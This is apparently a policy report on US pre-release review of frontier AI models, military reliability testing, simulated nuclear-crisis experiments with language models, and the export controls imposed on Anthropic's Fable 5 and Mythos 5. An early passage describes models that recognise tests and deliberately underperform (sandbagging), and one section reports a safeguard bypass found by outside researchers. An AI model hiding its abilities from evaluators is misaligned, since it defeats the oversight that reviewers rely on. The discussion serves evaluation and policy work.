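Even an orderly review can understate what a model can do. One cause is weak elicitation, meaning the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. A criminal may spend months improving the instructions and tools around a model, while Heron's reviewers have a week. A token limit can also hide ability, as UK AISI's ranges showed.

The results also depend on which tests reviewers choose. The security expert Alex Stamos, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, called the available security evaluations "not fantastic". He said Anthropic's Mythos beats other models significantly on some and only slightly on others, and that its real strength is writing working exploits. A review that used the wrong tests could miss that strength. Developers can help by giving reviewers their own best tools.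 If a model's score is still rising when time runs out, reviewers should treat it as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

Some models may also recognise that they are being tested, for example because a simulated company has no old emails or its staff never reply to messages. A model that notices could act more cautiously than it would on a real network, or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Reviewers can't tell from the score alone whether a model is holding back or incapable. They can make the network more realistic, read the model's working notes, and compare its results with and without obvious clues. They can also train a copy on similar tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears, but this takes time and probably requires access to the weights.

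Other abilities don't exist yet at the time of the review. In July somebody might write a program that runs fifty copies of Heron together and shares what each one learns with the rest. A test in March could not include that program. The only remedy is to test again after release, which NIST's earlier agreements allowed, but the June order provides for access only before release. Finding an ability after release is still useful if the model is hosted, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

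Bad luck can also hide an ability. A model with a 20 percent chance of taking over a network on each attempt would fail all twelve about 7 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time, reviewers would need 59 attempts. Studying those attempts at 15 hours each would occupy all six experts for more than 18 working days. Thirty days is therefore much better suited to catching an obviously dangerous model than to establishing that a model is safe.

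### Secret tests and public rules

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a foreign government to tell which American models are worth stealing, and perhaps which kinds of attack the NSA finds most worrying. Secret tasks also stay useful for longer, because nobody can train a model on the answers.

These arguments apply to the tests and the threshold, which the order makes classified, but not to much of the rest of the framework. A foreign spy would gain little from learning how a developer asks for a review or what happens when the 30 days end. The administration has apparently chosen to keep at least some of the framework secret, since, according to tportal, a White House official said it would not necessarily publish material that isn't classified.

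American companies, on the other hand, lose a good deal by not knowing the details. People in the industry told Semafor they worried that firms outside the August briefing may decline to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the White House was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

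Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats. There is no sign that anything like this has happened, but nobody outside the process could currently rule it out. Nor could they rule out an honest mistake, such as a faulty test that clears a dangerous model. By contrast, the government crash-tests cars and publishes the results, so an independent engineer can question a rating.

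A compromise would keep the tests classified but make the trigger for review public, as De Mooy suggests. The trigger could be the amount of computation used in training, a high score on a public hacking benchmark, or a developer's finding that a model has reached the developer's highest risk level, as OpenAI found with Astra. The NSA would still apply a secret threshold, and a few outside experts with security clearances could check its tests for mistakes.

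Afterwards, officials would publish a short notice. For Heron, it might give the review dates, the fingerprint of the version tested, and whether the developer made changes before release. Officials could withhold details of any flaws until software makers had fixed them. An adversary would learn that the United States had examined Heron, which it could have guessed from the public trigger. Customers and Congress would learn whether the review took place and whether it covered the version on sale, which they can't reliably find out now.

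## Whether the models are reliable enough for military decisions

Reviews before release assess what a model could do in the wrong hands, but an officer using the model also needs to know whether its answers are right. She can learn very little about that from its score on a hacking test, because a model that is excellent at breaking into networks can still misread a supply table. There is decent evidence that models are reliable enough for office work that a person can check, but little public evidence that they are reliable enough for targeting or for advice in a crisis. Experiments with language models in simulated wars mostly show that the models' answers depend heavily on how researchers set up the question.

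### Testing a system for a job

TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) is the set of checks that a system passes before and during military use. To test a tool that marks vehicles in drone video, for example, engineers run it on recorded footage and count its mistakes. In evaluation, they judge whether the unit that will use it can accept that many mistakes. Verification means checking the tool against its written specification, such as a requirement to work at dusk. Validation means finding out whether the specification described the real job, usually by giving the tool to soldiers on an exercise. The tool could pass verification but fail validation if the specification didn't cover what to do with a lorry under a camouflage net.

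A general-purpose language model is harder to test like this because its uses range from leave policies to plans of attack, and no single specification covers them all. Its inputs are also open-ended. The video tool receives only video, so testers can collect a fair sample of roads and weather, but they can't do the same for everything that three million people might type. Test results also apply only to the version tested, and Hegseth wants each new version within 30 days of its public release.

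If a headquarters can tolerate one serious error in 1,000 answers, testers need about 3,000 independent trials with no serious errors to be 95 percent confident that a model meets that standard, because zero errors in n trials implies a true rate below roughly 3/n. An expert who takes five minutes to mark each answer would spend 250 hours on them. The Pentagon could do that for one important task, but not for every task on GenAI.mil each time a supplier changes its model.

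### Approving a model for one use

In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, argues that developers and the Pentagon should score a model's accuracy under the conditions of a specific mission and accredit it for that use alone. A general model could still coordinate the work, but narrow tools that had passed their own tests would carry it out. For example, if a planner asked which bridges on a route could carry a 60-tonne tank, the model would look up the load limits in a database instead of answering from memory. Testers would then only have to check that the model used the database properly and reported the result faithfully.

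This seems right for consequential tasks, but staff have already built hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, and nobody is going to accredit each one. Uses can also change after approval. A unit might get approval to use a model to summarise patrol reports, and a month later somebody might ask it which of the villages in the reports looks hostile. An instruction in a user manual probably wouldn't prevent this, but software that accepts only certain requests could.

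ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September in which Hegseth set rules for a different technology, counter-drone systems. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim or time-limited approvals while they finish the paperwork. Commanders are to consider the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the system.

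Those rules are sensible for a radio jammer, which behaves the same way from month to month, but they would be harder to apply to a language model. A developer that retrains its model may not know whether the change is material until someone repeats the tests, and the rule is meant to avoid that repetition.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has a separate policy on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoD Directive 3000.09*, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. One stated purpose of the 2023 version is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as a missile homing in on an ambulance.

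The central requirement is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and where it is used. An officer may only need to decide when to switch on a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since nobody could approve each shot in time. Most people would expect much more human judgment over a drone hunting for vehicles in a city.

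The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them or require a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point before the 2023 revision, which changed neither fact. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits.

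The directive imposes three main duties:

- Testing: engineers must verify and validate the hardware and software and try the weapon under realistic operational conditions.
- Control: people must be able to intervene if the weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI policies.
- Review: senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them, unless an exemption applies.

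CSIS mentions cyber weapons among the directive's exemptions, and frontier models are most capable in cyber operations. The directive also barely covers advice. If a model ranks fifty possible targets and an officer picks from the list, a person has selected the target, so the ranking probably doesn't trigger the senior review, even if the officer approved the top ten in a minute. For now, language models are more likely to affect who gets killed through lists like this than by firing weapons themselves.

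### The update due in September

In NSPM-11, Trump gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive and told him to review it every year. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published that week, noted that the deadline was about to expire. No new text seems to have been announced publicly by early December. Either the update is late or the Pentagon has withheld it, which would be a change from 2023, when it cleared the directive for public release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "appropriate levels of human judgment" is still the standard.

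People had wanted different things from the revised rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wanted the definitions updated because there is no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. The Washington Examiner piece argued that better definitions would not be enough and that engineers should build human control into the weapons. Nguyen and Horowitz wanted Congress to write the revised rules into law once Hegseth had issued them.

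The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, approving the new version in April without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future. According to the chapter, humans initiate actions in current practice. It foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any.

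A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine describes a possible future, so it is compatible with the official's account of the present. But the published version of Directive 3000.09 does not require what the official promised.

Hegseth is also setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The planners think Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The command will need to know what the revised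 directive requires because its job will be to field large numbers of unmanned weapons quickly.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used simulated wars to test the advice models give or the choices they make. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in a game where one model ran eight countries for 14 days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual further training on human feedback. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

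Those models are now several generations old, but three experiments from 2026 use newer ones. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) has pairs of models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and choose their moves at the same time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) has models choose a single move in a board game about a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) poses multiple-choice questions written by experts in international relations.

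| Experiment | Models | Amount of data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and rivals | 10 games per setting | Score for each action, from −2 (such as peace talks) to 60 (nuclear attack) |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model | 10 games per setting | The same score |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Highest step reached on a 30-step ladder |
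| Touchent | Nine, from six developers | 30 runs per model, scenario and language | Share of runs with a nuclear launch |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, American and Chinese | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | Share of answers choosing nuclear threats or use |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of Payne's 21 games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding to its opponent, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. Full nuclear war broke out three times, twice because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more escalatory one to simulate accidents.

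By contrast, Jensen and colleagues found that every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to their crisis questions. Threats were more common, appearing in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, which allows a rough comparison. It launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of Touchent's game. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's games, and in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference is that a game gives the model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. At 2 percent a turn, a player would use one at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. The rules probably explain the rest of the gap. In Touchent's game, launching always wins, the victim can't retaliate, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians. Payne's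 players can also win, whereas the multiple-choice questions from Jensen and colleagues give the model nothing to win.

### How much the set-up matters

Smaller changes also affect the results a lot. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain some of the difference, but real crises have deadlines too.

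The language a model works in can matter as much. In a version of Touchent's game where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to do all its reasoning in English, the English rate rose to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate for the same English prompt was 37 percent. Five of the nine models launched nearly every time in any language, so changing the language is not a general remedy. But an American and a Japanese headquarters could apparently give the same model the same facts and get different advice.

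Elbaum and Panter treat this sensitivity as good news. They repeated Rivera's game with a small model with little safety training, which should have made it hard to restrain. Telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

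Elbaum and Panter's remedies take little effort, and any staff using a model for planning should probably try them. However, the experiment tested only one model, with ten games per setting, and a lower escalation score doesn't necessarily mean better advice. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered every time would have scored very well. If adding fewer than fifty words can halve escalation, adding different words could presumably increase it, so whoever writes the standing instructions for a headquarters' model would have real influence over what the commander reads.

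Even with fixed instructions, a model may answer the same question differently each time. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Asking ten times and reporting the spread would help, but consistent answers are not necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on crisis questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

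Models' choices also vary with the country they are advising. They picked nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This may partly reflect real doctrine, since some countries do threaten early nuclear use. But Elbaum and Panter report that in an earlier benchmark, models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. The two benchmarks used different models and different measures, so a result on one test may not hold on another.

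It is doubtful that these results predict the advice a real commander would get. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their options left out things a real adviser would suggest, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they let models reject the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control and proposed conditional cooperation each time. None of the three 2026 experiments tested the versions the Pentagon uses, with its own documents and instructions, or measured whether advice changed a person's decision.

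So the experiments are poor evidence that a model would persuade a general to start a nuclear war. They are better evidence that models' answers are unstable, because the instability appeared in quite different set-ups and with models from many developers. That instability would be especially dangerous in a crisis, since rewording a question could reverse the answer.

### Ten thousand vehicles

In targeting, even a perfectly stable model can flag more harmless vehicles than hostile ones when hostile vehicles are rare. Suppose a camera watches 10,000 vehicles on the roads around a town, 100 of them hostile, and a classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of the hostile vehicles and 95 percent of the harmless ones. It flags 95 hostile vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 16 percent of the 590 flagged vehicles are hostile.

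In general, if a share p of the vehicles is hostile, s is the chance that the classifier flags a hostile one and c is the chance that it passes a harmless one, then the share of flagged vehicles that are hostile is:

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The supplier could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy even though about five in six of the vehicles on the list would be harmless, such as farm trucks and buses. A test using 500 hostile and 500 harmless vehicles would hide this, because the classifier would flag 500 vehicles, of which 475 would be hostile, and the list would look 95 percent right. Testers need to know roughly how rare the targets are where the unit will operate, and to recalculate the share of flagged vehicles that are hostile when the unit moves.

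A second check improves matters a great deal if it is independent, meaning that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

| Stage | Hostile | Harmless | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Also confirmed by an independent check, 95% right | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Confirmed instead by a checker who accepts half the false alarms | 90 | 248 | 27% |

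The independent check removes almost all the false alarms but also causes about five more hostile vehicles to be missed. More than one in five vehicles on the list are still harmless, an error rate that would be acceptable for deciding where to send a patrol but not for deciding what to bomb.

It is hard to get an independent check on a model's reading of a picture. Running the same model on the same picture again doesn't provide one, because whatever made a tractor look like a rocket launcher is still in the picture. An analyst who sees the picture with the model's label already on it may not provide one either. Radio intercepts or a soldier with binoculars would be much better.

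### When people lean on the machine

A human checker may accept a machine's false alarms because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against other evidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after getting advice from a person or an algorithm. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Participants' reliance on the advice also depended on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

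The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so trained officers may do better. But many new users of GenAI.mil probably have a little knowledge, and suppliers tend to describe their products as highly competent. A language model may also be more persuasive than the experiment's algorithm, because it can explain a wrong answer fluently. In the biology trial, beginners couldn't easily spot the models' mistakes about genetic sequences, and an officer won't always be able to spot a mistake about a place she has never seen.

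Time pressure makes human review less reliable. If a system suggests 300 targets in an eight-hour shift, the officer reviewing them has 96 seconds for each. She may open the video every time at first, but after three weeks in which nearly every suggestion looked fine, she will be tempted to read only the label before approving. If she does, the unit will make errors as often as the system does, even though a human still approves each target.

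The Pentagon's April doctrine tells the armed forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the Bloomberg report. A unit could measure overreliance directly by slipping known false alarms into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services do something similar with images of fake weapons. If the catch rate fell from 90 percent to 50 percent over a month, the commander would know that the human check was failing before a mistake killed anyone.

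### Errors in real operations

There seems to be no well-sourced public account from 2026 of a frontier language model causing a military mistake, but this is weak evidence that the models are reliable. Press reports of Claude's use in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran don't establish how often its output was wrong. Errors in a model's advice are also hard to trace, because the record will show which officer approved a strike but may not show which summary she read beforehand.

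The Pentagon has announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg mentioned the investigation in its report on the targeting doctrine because the doctrine has a new section on civilian harm. NDTV's version of the report contains no evidence that AI helped choose the target, so it doesn't support treating the strike as an AI failure.

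### Which uses the evidence supports

The best-supported uses are those where a mistake does little harm and a person can check the answer against something other than the model's own explanation. For example, a clerk can compare a summary with the original document, and an engineer can test a suspected software flaw by trying to trigger it. Drafting job descriptions also fits, although nobody has published how often the drafts are wrong.

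Using a model to suggest options for a war game or planning exercise is also reasonable, provided that staff ask the same question several times and challenge the answers, because a bad idea in an exercise wastes only a few hours.

Using models to sort intelligence is more doubtful than it looks, because some of their errors go unseen. If a model ranks 10,000 intercepted messages and analysts read the top 500, they will soon notice any useless ones. They won't notice an important message ranked 6,000th unless somebody regularly reads a random sample of the low-ranked messages. The use seems defensible with such sampling, since it is how analysts would learn how often the model ranks important messages too low.

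No public test gives a general-purpose model's error rate under field conditions, either for identifying targets or for operating fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic thought its own model too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon may have good classified results on either use, but no published evidence would allow an outsider to conclude that a language model is ready to pick targets, let alone fire at them.

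Of all the uses of these models, advice in a nuclear crisis has the least support. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model could still shape the assessments and options the decision-maker receives. A president could keep that commitment by choosing freely among three options, even if a model wrote all three and would have written different ones on a second attempt.

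## Whether review stays voluntary when the government has other powers

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of AI models before release. Developers may refuse the review, and the order contains no penalty for refusing, but officials have other powers over AI companies. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew both from every customer. No developer seems to have refused a review so far, so the consequences of refusing haven't been tested directly. The indirect evidence suggests that refusing would be risky, at least for a company with foreign customers.

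### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards.

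Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research, according to Gizmodo.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

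Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence and legal basis for the restriction and his criteria for ending it. They requested answers by 26 June in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). It is unclear whether he replied.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, allowing it to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the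 right to change the list "at any time".

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

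The order therefore lasted 18 days. The approved Mythos partners had permission after 14 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for 19. This is why Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, seems to disagree with The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, which describes a freeze of roughly three weeks.

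### How dangerous was it?

The government has given its reasons mostly through interviews and social media. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House adviser. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He compared what the bypass made possible to a working cyber weapon and called the export order a last resort.

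Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, which weaker competing models could also find. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. The company argued that no frontier developer could release anything if officials applied this standard to everyone.

Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument about severity. Outsiders can test the public models it named, and officials do not appear to have published any evidence against the comparison. The company also says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that of the old set, a recall is hard to justify. But this is Anthropic's account of the government testers' conclusions, and the testers have not published their own.

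The government has a stronger case that its initial request was feasible, since Anthropic produced a fix in under three weeks. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks also wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible, which suggests that officials were not trying to ruin the company.

Another reason may have been American concern, reported by Semafor, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company. That concern would fit the law Lutnick cited much better than a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards does.

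An export order is also an odd way to recall an unsafe product. Lutnick's order let Anthropic keep serving Americans, including criminals, and Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide only because it couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that checks nationality could keep its American customers under a similar order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find out which staff count as foreign nationals and which internal tools send requests to the models.

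### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a named item now needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule, and the department does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter was broader, covering every foreign person.

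He cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence service in certain countries, such as China or Russia. The four House members asked whether Lutnick had gone through the consultation and public notice that, in their reading, the act requires before he can label something an emerging technology.

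The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. For example, if a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa reads her employer's secret design for a controlled radar, the employer has exported the design to Canada. A Canadian colleague with permanent residence could read it without a licence.

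It is much less clear that prompting a model and getting an answer is like reading the radar design. Whether the two are alike depends on what Commerce thinks a developer exports.

| Possible export | People affected | Argument for control | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who gets a copy | The weights are the technology itself | Ordinary users never receive them |
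| Certain answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive them | The answer may be information needed to make a controlled hacking tool | Lutnick named two models, not any kind of answer |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | With enough answers, a rival could distil the model | The department has said that potential access is not a release |

The objection to treating all access as an export has considerable support. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions since. In January the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote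 access. The bill would be mostly unnecessary if the department already had that power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to a model with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export. It would be strange to treat access to a model more strictly because someone might laboriously reconstruct the model from its answers.

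Commerce can reply that distillation is already happening, and Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities by asking them huge numbers of questions. This is a fair point about bulk use, but it doesn't justify stopping a nurse in Dublin from asking ten questions a day.

A weaker argument for Anthropic is that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers this argument plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that users never receive the model, because in that case Anthropic has not disseminated the model to them.

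Lutnick's legal position looks strongest on model weights and weakest on foreigners' use of the public version inside the United States. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay describes the order's backing as "novel and uncertain". Their views differ less than these descriptions suggest, since Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use is an export.

No court seems to have settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The outcome is unclear, but the controls ended a week later, so a judge may well find nothing left to decide. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Officials could therefore still rely on Lutnick's theory for the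 next model, without a court having tested it.

In November the department wrote a general rule on remote access, but it applied the licence requirement to chips. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters need permission to ship advanced chips to a data centre they know will sell large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The department set a numerical threshold and invited public comments. Officials could do something similar for models. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a control based on technical criteria, so that every developer would know what worries the government.

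### GPT-5.6 and the polite request

On the same Friday that Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI began the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested. The company called the arrangement a "short-term step".

It is still unclear how much control officials had. OpenAI's wording could mean that it only sent them a list of partners, but Semafor called the partners government-approved, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, called them vetted. Nobody has said publicly which official made the request, what the reviewers found, or whether anyone mentioned export controls. There is no sign that OpenAI received an is-informed letter.

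OpenAI could see the risk without receiving a letter, because its main competitor's best public model had been offline for two weeks after that company refused a request from the same administration. OpenAI may also have agreed for reasons of its own, such as a real concern about misuse or a wish to influence the permanent framework. But according to Axios, OpenAI said that the reviews were not sustainable.

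The GPT-5.6 launch weakens the suspicion that officials cared only about Anthropic. Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that criticism of the limits on both companies was mounting by the end of June. Officials still treated the two companies differently. They made a request of OpenAI that left it with some customers, but they threatened Anthropic with prosecution. Officials would say that they had first made a request of Anthropic and that it refused.

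### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Export controls help the government keep a model from people, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to obtaining one. Under Title I, the president can make companies put defence orders ahead of their other work. Other parts of the act allow loans and incentives, voluntary agreements with industry, and demands for information. Biden used the information power in Title VII for his AI reporting rules, so there is some precedent for making developers hand over test results.

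Reports that the Pentagon threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic are well supported. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) attributes the warning to defence officials. Rozenshtein, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), also describes the threat. He thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which would have been a much bigger step than Biden's use of the act.

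The Pentagon could have made either of two demands. The milder one was to supply the existing Claude without the contract's limits on use. The regulations on priority orders generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so the two sides would disagree about whether Claude without limits was a product Anthropic already sold or one it had never offered. The harsher demand was to retrain Claude without its safety training, which would force engineers to build something new that they believed to be dangerous. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University quoted by AP, said that officials had never used the act for either purpose.

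The administration did not use the Defense Production Act this time either. Trump instead told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it", as quoted in Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). That statement would have been hard to explain in court if the Pentagon had also claimed to need Claude badly enough to compel Anthropic to supply it.

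Most of the Defense Production Act may have lapsed. Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026, though a few provisions do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill described in the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would renew the expiring provisions for five years, but it is unclear whether Congress passed that bill or a shorter extension in time. During an earlier lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably still place priority orders under some existing ones.

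### What a refusal might cost

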